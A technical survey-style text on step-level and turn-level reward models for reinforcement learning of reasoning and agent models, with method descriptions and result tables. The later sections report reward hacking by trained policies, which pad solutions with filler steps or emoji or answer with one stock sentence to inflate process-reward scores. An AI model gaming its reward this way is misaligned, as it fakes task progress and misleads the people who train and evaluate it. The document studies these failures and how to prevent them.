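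*Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) labels steps using rollouts instead of human annotators, then uses the resulting PRM for both selection and training. A model called the completer finishes the solution eight times from the end of each step. A hard label marks the step as good if any completion reaches the right answer, while a soft label records the fraction that do. Math-Shepherd generates these completions only once, to build the PRM's training data, whereas VinePPO uses similar completions directly as value estimates.

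With four completions per step, hard labels matched human judgement on 86% of a sample of 160 steps. Accuracy fell with more completions, because a wrong step gets a good label if even one completion reaches the correct answer. If 10% of completions from a wrong step reach the correct answer, the step has a 34% chance of getting a good label with four completions and a 57% chance with eight.

Shao and colleagues ran PPO with either an ORM's score at the end or the PRM's score after each step. The table shows accuracy when the trained model gives one answer per problem.

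| Training | GSM8K, LLaMA2 7B | MATH, LLaMA2 7B | GSM8K, Mistral 7B | MATH, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| PPO with ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with step rewards | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The paper's headline result is Mistral's rise from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K. PPO with the ORM accounts for 3.9 points of that rise, and step rewards add the other 2.3. Across the four columns, step rewards add between 0.8 and 2.4 points. Each of these gains is less than two standard errors, though all four are positive.

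The experiment also shows how a PRM can become outdated. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among Mistral's solutions to MATH problems with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After Mistral had trained on the PRM's rewards, majority voting was more accurate, at 42.3% compared with 41.1% for the PRM. Shao and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved policy.

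### Rewarding progress

Rollout labels estimate the chance of success from each step, and using that chance as the reward causes trouble. Suppose a policy starts with a 0.4 chance of solving a problem. It sets up the right equation, makes a sign error, then corrects it and gives the right answer.

| | Sets up equation | Makes sign error | Corrects it and answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success afterwards | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | – |
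| Reward equal to the chance | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Reward equal to the change | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.7 | 0.6 |

If the reward for each step is the chance of reaching a correct answer from there, the sign error still gets a positive reward. This also rewards padding, since restating the equation after the first step would earn another 0.8. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, the error gets −0.5 and the restatement gets 0. The changes add up to the final result minus the starting chance, so padding can't raise the total.

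Jia and colleagues construct a task in which the policy that maximises the summed chances of success scores below the best policy by at least a third of the full reward scale. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, saw a similar failure in practice. When they rewarded each step with a strong model's chance of finishing the solution, the policy learned only to rephrase the question, because the strong model could still solve the problem from there.

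Measuring the change under the policy's own chances has a different problem. These changes are the policy's advantages, and an outcome reward already produces them on average, so adding them to the reward only changes the size of the average update. VinePPO gained from such changes by estimating them with less noise. To supply a different signal, Setlur and colleagues measure progress under another model, which they call the prover. Each step's multiplier is

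$$\Psi_t = Q^{\pi}(s_t, a_t) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's chance of success after the step, $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the prover's chance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. Each step gets credit only for its own progress under the prover, because adding the progress of later steps would make the terms cancel, as in potential-based shaping.

The prover mustn't be too weak or too strong. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the best one succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A good step that raises the policy's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore raises this prover's chance from $1-0.9^K$ to $1-0.8^K$.

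| Prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover separates good steps from bad ones most clearly here, while the best-of-32 prover succeeds almost regardless of the step. A prover can even be weaker than the policy, as long as it distinguishes between the policy's steps and doesn't rank them very differently from the policy.

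Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict this progress and used the predictions as rewards in reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Compared with outcome rewards alone, progress rewards raised test accuracy by about 7 points, and the models needed roughly a sixth of the training to reach the same accuracy. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, even though both soon outperformed it.

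The 2-billion-parameter policy trained on progress also kept more variety in its solutions than the one trained on outcomes. With 64 or more samples per problem, the outcome-trained policy was less likely to produce at least one correct solution than the model before reinforcement learning. The progress-trained policy was more likely to produce one than the outcome-trained policy at every sample size up to 128. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because progress rewards reinforce a promising step even if the rest of the solution fails. They say earlier PRMs with automatic labels improved on ORMs by only 1 to 2%.

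### Step scores from outcome labels

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) avoids step labels altogether. It builds on the fact that a DPO-trained model's probabilities imply a reward for each token. An implicit PRM scores a whole response by comparing a trainable model $\pi_\phi$ with a frozen reference model:

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

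Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $\sigma(r_\phi)$ predicts whether the final answer is right. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the developer can stop the sum at any point to score an unfinished response. The partial sum has an exact meaning:

$$\beta \sum_{i \le t} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\big]$$

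The quantity $e^{r_\phi/\beta}$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response. Averaging it over the reference model's completions cancels the part after token $t$ and leaves the ratio for the text so far. The partial sum is therefore a kind of value that gives more weight to better completions. If half the completions score 2 and half score 0, with $\beta = 1$, the partial sum is 1.43, while the average score is 1.

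When used to select among answers to MATH problems, implicit PRMs gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the resources needed for development than the alternatives. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the results further.

Cui's method, PRIME, uses an implicit PRM in reinforcement learning. Because the PRM needs only outcome labels, it can keep learning alongside the policy. In each round, the policy writes solutions, a program checks the answers, and the PRM trains on the results. The policy then learns from both the answer check and the PRM's token rewards. Updating the PRM in each round addresses the staleness that affected Math-Shepherd's fixed PRM.

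Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved average results on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the fine-tuned model. That figure includes the benefit of reinforcement learning itself. Compared with training with the answer check alone, PRIME reached the same training reward in about 40% of the steps, and its final reward was 6.9% higher.

### Do implicit scores find the right step?

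An implicit PRM's training data constrain only the total reward for each response. Suppose a correct solution needs a total of 3. The model could assign most of that to the decisive step or to answer formatting that correct solutions happen to share, and both would fit the label equally well.

Gao, Chen and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of implicit PRMs in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026). Their alternative, IPVRM, keeps the log-ratio but divides the partial sum by the number of tokens and trains the resulting average to predict the final outcome at every token. This fits the score for partial text directly, as the lookahead term in Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling does.

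With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, IPVRM averaged an F1 score of 39.1 on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 25.4 for a standard implicit PRM and 27.8 for a DPO-trained reward model. In selection, its accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 26.3% for the implicit PRM. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the policy averaged 16.3% with IPVRM and 14.0% with the DPO-trained model, a gain of about 2 points compared with 11 points in finding errors. Also updating likely tokens that the policy had not sampled raised its average to 16.7%.

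### Why DeepSeek gave up on PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in the first version of the R1 paper, in January 2025. It gave three reasons:

1. General reasoning has no clear unit that counts as a step.
2. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
3. A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up takes more computation and complicates the run.

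DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search, but concluded that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were small compared with the resources they required. PRIME partly addresses this problem because it needs no step labels and scores every token, but it still trains a second model throughout the run.

In the same month, the Qwen team found that rollout labels produced worse PRMs than labels from people or from a language-model judge. A completer can recover from a wrong step or fail after a correct one, so a rollout measures the chance of success rather than the correctness of the step. To address this, the team kept only examples on which the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed.

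*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports later figures that fit this account. It compares two PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels scored 28.9 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5. A Qwen PRM with 72 billion parameters, trained on labels from both rollouts and a stronger model, scored 78.3.

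Shao and colleagues had found the opposite in selection, where their rollout labels beat PRM800K on MATH. Their dataset was four times as large and came from models like the ones they were testing, whereas PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4. The two tests also differ, because a PRM can select well by detecting wrong final answers even if it can't locate the error in the reasoning. The Qwen team found signs of this in existing PRMs, which often gave their lowest score to the step containing the final answer.

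Whether the noise matters in training depends on what the reward is for. If the developer cares only about the final answer, it may be fine for a rollout-based PRM to reward a flawed step that usually leads to a correct answer. But this kind of PRM is unsuitable for producing reasoning that people can trust. Zhang treats any PRM's score as a proxy until someone has calibrated it against real continuations or interventions.

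### Verifiers that learn to check steps

TIPS, a method from Fan and colleagues, trains a language model to verify solutions. The verifier reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that final prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to everything the verifier wrote. The step labels never affect the reward, so the method relies on careful checking leading to better predictions.

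A solution might claim, for example, that 0 raised to an enormous power is 1, because any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A verifier that detects the swapped base and exponent can confidently reject the answer, so training reinforces detecting such errors.

The table shows average ProcessBench scores.

| Model | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
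| Same model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted | None | 63.8 |
| Same model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
| Implicit PRM on Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

During training, the instruct model's step-checking score rose by 13.9 points when it wrote out its reasoning before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a related finding, that language models trained with reinforcement learning can develop a PRM-like ability to judge their own work.

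Fan and colleagues support the method with a bound from information theory. Let $Z$ be the verifier's reasoning, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the verifier can tell before reasoning. If the verifier's verdicts are wrong with probability $P_e$, the information that the reasoning carries about the steps satisfies

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

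Here $H$ measures remaining uncertainty in bits, and $H_b(P_e)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $P_e$. If the outcome starts at even odds, the verdicts end up 90% accurate, and the step labels would fully determine the outcome, the bound is 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the verifier can find an error, because knowing only that a solution contains one somewhere already counts as information about its steps. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts on whole solutions improved quickly during training, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both. Fan and colleagues recommend starting from a model that already reasons well, and stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter.

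Training raised the thinking model's ProcessBench score by 25 points, but better step-checking did little to improve how well it selected solutions. When choosing among eight solutions, the model averaged 72.8% before training and 73.3% after. A perfect selector would have reached 78.1%. These experiments don't use the verifier's step labels to train a policy. Doing so would also take a lot of compute, since the instruct verifier wrote about 1,800 tokens for each solution it checked.

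### How much step rewards add in training

The comparisons that isolate step rewards in reinforcement learning give a wide range of results.

| Step rewards | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled PRM, expert iteration | ORM | 3.2 points lower accuracy |
| Math-Shepherd | ORM | 0.8 to 2.4 points higher accuracy |
| Progress under a prover | Outcome rewards | About 7 points higher accuracy, up to 6 times faster |
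| PRIME | Answer check | 6.9% higher training reward, about 2.5 times faster |

A fixed PRM that scores correctness or the chance of success adds a couple of points at best. The larger gains came from rewarding progress under a different model and from updating the PRM during training. In both cases, the reduction in training steps was more striking than the rise in accuracy, but it doesn't account for the resources needed to build or run the PRM. The two experiments used policies of at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't refute DeepSeek's judgement about large runs.

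If a developer has a reliable answer checker and a policy that sometimes succeeds, step rewards mainly help the policy learn faster. They are more useful when people will read and rely on the reasoning. Final-answer accuracy can't measure whether that reasoning is sound, and of these four comparisons, only the one by Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct answers.

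## Assigning credit across the turns of a long agent task

A chain of reasoning is one uninterrupted response. An agent works in turns instead: it writes a response that calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result and then writes the next response. The reward usually still arrives only once, when the task has succeeded or failed. Zhang's 2026 survey gives typical lengths for one attempt:

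| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated housework or shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Besides being longer, agent tasks differ from single responses because tool replies involve chance. When a model only writes text, the change in value after each token is that token's advantage. After a tool call, the change also depends on the reply, so it equals the call's advantage only when averaged over many replies. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 chance of success before it calls an online service. Nine times in ten the call works and raises the chance to 0.6. Otherwise it times out, and the chance falls to 0.2. The average change is +0.06, so making the call was a good decision, even though an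 attempt that times out shows a change of −0.3.

The training program may also be unable to resume a task from an earlier turn. VinePPO needs only the text so far to resume a mathematical solution. For an agent's task, the program must also restore the files, web pages and databases to their state at that point, which is feasible in a simulator but often impossible on a live website. The text may not show whether that state was restored, because an agent that queries a database sees only the results of its queries.

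### A failed task with mostly useful turns

Suppose an agent has to name the river that flows through the birthplace of a novel's author. Its chance of success is 0.3 at the start, and it takes five turns:

| Turn | Chance afterwards | Change | Whole-attempt multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for the novel and finds the author | 0.45 | +0.15 | −0.3 |
| 2. Searches for the author and finds the birthplace | 0.65 | +0.20 | −0.3 |
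| 3. Repeats the same search | 0.65 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 4. Searches for the town and finds a page that names the river | 0.90 | +0.25 | −0.3 |
| 5. Answers with another river from that page | 0 | −0.90 | −0.3 |

A whole-attempt update with a baseline of 0.3 discourages the three good searches as strongly as the wrong answer.

Agents often find a result containing the answer but still answer wrongly. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) counts the search tokens that agents write up to the first such result. Between 38% and 51% of these tokens belong to attempts that later answered wrongly, so the blame they receive offsets the credit that similar searches earn in successful attempts.

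One turn can also deserve nearly all the credit. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a search agent has to identify a small brand. Its first search returns a snippet containing the brand's name, and that turn gets a credit of 5.48. The next two turns get 0.06 and 0.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GRPO already samples several attempts at each task, and some of them pass through the same page or room. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these crossings to compare individual turns without generating anything extra. Their method, GiGPO, works as follows:

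1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting state.
2. The program finds every environment state that occurs more than once, whether in different attempts or within one, and collects the actions taken there.
3. It gives each action a discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by $\gamma$ for every turn between the action and the reward.
4. It subtracts the average return of the actions taken from that state, and in one version also divides by their standard deviation. The result is the step advantage $A^S$.
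5. It adds this to the usual whole-attempt advantage $A^E$, giving $A = A^E + \omega A^S$, with $\omega = 1$ in the experiments.

In the paper's illustration, three actions start from the same page of search results in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. One attempt opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and succeeds. Another attempt clicks through to the next page and fails. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the agent buys the first item right after opening it:

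| Action | Discounted return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Open the first item (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Open the second item (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The wrong item still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from the mistake. Its credit differs from the right item's only because of the discount, so with $\gamma = 1$ the two would be equal.

In ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, more than 65% of states recurred throughout training, and GiGPO's extra calculation added about half a second to iterations of 363 seconds. But some of those states recurred because agents were moving in loops. GiGPO also needs states to match exactly, which is less likely in a complex environment, and if no state recurs, it reduces to GRPO. It provides no more training signal than GRPO on a task that every attempt fails, since every return is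 zero. And because it matches the state of the environment rather than the conversation, it may compare two agents that are viewing the same page but read different things before reaching it.

### Testing a segment that a judge proposes

Rollouts can measure a turn's value directly, but running them from every turn of an agent task is expensive. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the number by testing one short segment per task. Their method is called ProVer:

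1. The program picks a task on which some of the eight attempts succeeded, but fewer than half, and takes one successful attempt.
2. A judge, GPT-5.4 mini, reads that attempt and searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties. It then proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the success.
3. The program restores the environment to its state just before the segment, and the policy finishes the task eight times. It does the same from the state just after the segment.
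4. The difference between the two success rates is the segment's estimated advantage. If it is positive, the program adds it to the GRPO advantage of every token in the segment. Otherwise the GRPO advantages stay as they were.

If two of the eight rollouts succeed from before the segment and six from after it, the segment's tokens get an extra 0.5.

The judge only selects which segments to test, so its output is never used as a reward. Sampling noise can still distort the bonuses. If the policy succeeds half the time from both the start and the end of a segment, the segment made no difference, but eight rollouts from each point will show a positive difference about 40% of the time. ProVer keeps only the positive differences, so its bonuses are too large on average.

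Choosing the segment well mattered more than having extra rollouts. With the judge choosing segments, Jung and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter policy scored 98.3% on ALFWorld and 47.9% on WebShop. It scored 94.0% and 42.4% with random selection, and 93.8% and 45.7% with plain GRPO. Giving GRPO the same number of additional attempts didn't raise its average score. Using the larger GPT-5.4 as the judge gave slightly worse results than using the mini version.

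ProVer wouldn't help with the river question, because it adds credit only to successful attempts. All five turns would keep their multiplier of −0.3.

### Asking one question per turn

Process reward models for mathematics usually need their own training. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an existing model, Jev 1.13, without training it further. Jev 1.13 is a closed model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. The paper's method, DM-PRM, gives the model the log of an attempt, including whether the attempt succeeded. For each turn, the model then estimates the probability that the turn made progress towards completing the task.

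Write $p_k$ for the answer on turn $k$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the answers across all the attempts at the task. The turn's advantage is

$$A_k = A^{\text{GRPO}} + w\,\frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\ 0.1)}$$

with $w = 1$ on ALFWorld and 0.3 on WebShop.

The answers can differ between turns even when every attempt fails. That was the case for 9 of 16 tasks in the first ALFWorld iteration and 14 of 16 in WebShop. In one such ALFWorld task, the turns that opened the fridge and the microwave and picked up the potato scored high, while turns that did nothing scored near zero. On the river question, a reliable model would rate the three useful searches above the repeated search and the wrong answer.

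These bonuses don't cancel over an attempt, so they can change which policy is best. Fan and colleagues ran into this problem on WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score low while its searches score high. Comparing every turn with one overall average taught the agent to browse more and buy less. They fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with purchases. If purchases average 0.2 and all turns average 0.5, a purchase that scores 0.4 now gets positive credit instead of negative.

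They also tried replacing the model with a simple rule that gave 1 to any valid action that had an effect and wasn't a repeat, and 0 to all others. The agent started looking around and checking its inventory, which satisfied the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations it succeeded on 11.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 37.1% for GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from a single run.

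### Gains over GRPO

The table shows success rates on the two benchmarks that all three papers used. The GiGPO rows are for the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method and policy | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, method | WebShop, GRPO | WebShop, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8 | 86.1 | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| GiGPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 75.2 |
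| ProVer, Qwen3.5-2B | 84.1 | 90.8 | 42.5 | 47.7 |
| ProVer, Qwen3.5-4B | 93.8 | 98.3 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| DM-PRM, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.3 | 90.0 | 59.1 | 72.2 |

The gains are large, but they depend on the set-up. GRPO with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 on ALFWorld in one paper and 66.3 in another. When Jung and colleagues ran GiGPO on Qwen3.5-4B, it scored 97.0 on ALFWorld but only 40.9 on WebShop, below GRPO. In Fan and colleagues' own comparison, GiGPO scored 86.3 on ALFWorld and 66.1 on WebShop, behind DM-PRM on both.

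All of these policies are small, and both benchmarks are simulators, where states recur exactly and a program can restore them. An ALFWorld attempt has at most 50 turns. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods would work for a large model repairing software over a hundred turns. DM-PRM is the easiest of the three to apply to that task because it needs neither repeated nor restored states, but its judgements would have to remain accurate on much longer logs.

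### Crediting a search by what it found

For search agents with a known reference answer, the retrieved documents provide another measure of progress. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, ask how much the documents raise the probability of that answer. If $D$ is the set of documents found so far and $y^*$ is the reference answer to question $x$, with $L$ tokens, the evidence score is

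$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L}\log \pi(y^* \mid x, D)$$

A frozen copy of the current policy calculates the agent's score from a prompt that contains only the question and the documents, so the agent can't raise it by writing guesses into its reasoning.

In the better-performing version, a search's credit is based on the score after the last search minus the score before that search. On the river question, finding the author's name may not make the river's name more likely, but the first search still gets credit for the page it eventually led to. The repeated search would otherwise get the same credit, so the method withholds positive credit from any search that returns no new documents.

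Across seven question-answering benchmarks, this raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 37.2% with GRPO to 38.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 37.8% to 42.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of the smaller model's attempts that contained duplicate queries also fell from 42% to 25%.

An ablation with the 3-billion-parameter model shows that the credit also has to go to the right tokens. Wang and colleagues applied the evidence credit only to the search query, not to the reasoning before it. This produced a signal for 98% of the questions on which every attempt had failed, but accuracy fell to 35.3%, below GRPO's. They argue that the credit needs to go to the reasoning because that is where the agent decides what to look for.

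### From a turn to its tokens

The simplest way to pass a turn's credit on to its tokens is to give each token the full amount, but if the loss then averages over all tokens in the batch, long turns count for more. *How Much, Then Where* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a six-token action with a credit of 0.6 contributes 3.6 to the sum, while a better action with three tokens and a credit of 1.0 contributes only 3.0. Averaging first over the tokens within each action, and then over the actions, restores the intended weights of 0.6 and 1.0.

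Their method, FACTOR, combines this averaging with uneven credit inside an action. If action $t$ has $L_t$ tokens and credit $A_t$, token $j$ gets the multiplier

$$\Psi_{t,j} = L_t\,\rho_{t,j}\,A_t, \qquad \rho_{t,j} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \rho_{t,j} = 1$$

The multipliers average $A_t$ however the credit is divided into shares $\rho_{t,j}$. For a three-token action with credit $A_t = 1.0$, shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give multipliers of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The shares come from a copy of the policy that is also given the environment's reply. Tokens that are more probable in hindsight get a larger share when the action's credit is positive and a smaller share when it is negative.

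Because no share is negative, FACTOR can't penalise a bad token inside a good action. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this possible by adding token-level adjustments that average zero within each turn, so the turn's average doesn't change.

FACTOR builds on SERL, an earlier method whose token weights didn't have to average to 1. As a result, SERL's weights changed the average credit of 28% of actions by more than 10%. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three training runs. ScienceWorld is a text-based simulator of scientific tasks.

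| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |
| FACTOR, averaging over all tokens | 90.3 | 80.4 | 45.1 |
| FACTOR, same credit for every action | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| FACTOR, even shares within an action | 92.2 | 80.8 | 46.8 |

Giving actions different credit and averaging within each action both helped on all three benchmarks. Dividing credit unevenly within an action helped on two and made no difference on ALFWorld, so it is the part to add last. FACTOR estimates each action's credit using rollouts from restored states, which requires 3.5 times as many environment interactions as SERL and takes 1.25 times as long.

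## Checking whether a denser reward helped or misled

A dense reward can mislead a policy even when every individual score looks reasonable, because the policy learns from the total. If the training program adds up a PRM's step scores, a concise five-step solution scoring 0.8 per step gets 4.0, while a rambling ten-step solution scoring 0.7 per step gets 7.0.

Subtracting 1 from every score creates the opposite fault. The tidy solution now gets −1.0 and the rambling one −3.0, but a response of one poor step, scored 0.5, gets −0.5 and an empty response gets 0, so the policy learns to stop early. Averaging the scores ranks the two solutions correctly but still rewards padding. Adding five restatements of the question, each scored 0.98, raises the tidy solution's average from 0.8 to 0.89.

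### Filler steps that outweigh the answer

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with PPO, adding a process reward model's score for each step to a reward of 5 for a correct answer. Six filler steps scoring 0.98 each were therefore worth more than a correct answer.

The policy learned to write filler. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (reward 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Solve" (0.93). Later steps were single words or emoji, which still earned between 0.12 and 0.20 each. The return for the whole response reached 146.42.

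Gao and colleagues tested two fixes. Write $p_k$ for the PRM's score after step $k$. Their Clip rule sets a threshold $\eta$ and gives no credit above it:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, a filler step scored 0.98 receives a reward of 0, and a wrong step scored 0.2 receives −0.7. Clip alone would favour short responses, but a policy that stops without answering misses the 5 points given for a right answer.

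Their Delta rule rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8, their rewards are 0.6, −0.5 and 0.8. Summing the rewards from each step onward, without the answer reward, gives returns of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. Each of these returns equals that step's own score, so adding steps doesn't raise it. Unlike potential-based shaping, Delta can still change which policy is best.

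The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set when the model always picks the most probable token (greedy) and when it samples.

| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| With normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
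| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Normalising the scores only delayed the failure, and a developer who stopped after two epochs would have missed it. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but added little to the plain answer check. With greedy decoding, the combined version led by 0.9 points on 5,000 test problems, which is about one standard error.

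Penalising length is a more familiar remedy, but it worked poorly when Gao and colleagues scored artificially padded solutions. For example, with a fixed penalty of 0.5 per step, a filler step scored at 0.98 still adds a net reward of 0.48. Dividing the total reward by length favoured solutions that repeated their last sentence often enough.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. In their method, PURE, the return from step $t$ is the lowest score from there to the end, and steps after the worst one get 0. Suppose the third of four steps is wrong:

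| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 (wrong) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Return with a sum | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Return with PURE | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

With a sum, even the wrong step has a positive return. With PURE, adding a step can never raise a solution's total. The program approximates this rule by multiplying each score $r_i$ by a weight:

$$\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

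At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the wrong step in this example gets over 99.9% of the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both rules. Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even when they added a reward for right answers. The policy learned to write the opening "thinking" steps, which scored well, and to leave out the solution. By step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With PURE, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached the same accuracy as training with an answer check in about 30% as many steps.

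PURE's best checkpoint averaged 49.3 with step scores alone, 48.3 with answer checks alone, and 53.3 with step scores plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems. Most of the combined version's lead comes from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems. It scored 82.5 there, while the other two scored 60.0. Without AMC23, the three averages are 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0. The combined version also led answer checks alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points on two other base models.

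With step scores alone, PURE delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the step reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. The policy had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these openings high scores even though no solution followed. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

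A badly chosen baseline also made responses too short. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline at every step, solutions with more steps got less credit for the same total reward. With a total of 0.6 and a baseline of 0.2, a two-step solution gets 0.2 and a six-step solution gets −0.6. The policy learned to put everything into a single step, which left the PRM no separate steps to score.

### Newer scorers are still exploitable

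Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems with only a PRM's score as the reward. With a Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

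The Qwen run scored each response by its worst step, so this minimum rule doesn't protect against empty answers. The same PRM had resisted a different attack, in which the researchers searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. Passing one robustness test therefore doesn't show that a scorer is safe to train against.

Tiwari and colleagues also reworded the Skywork-trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy had barely changed. AIME is very hard for a model this small, so this is a severe test.

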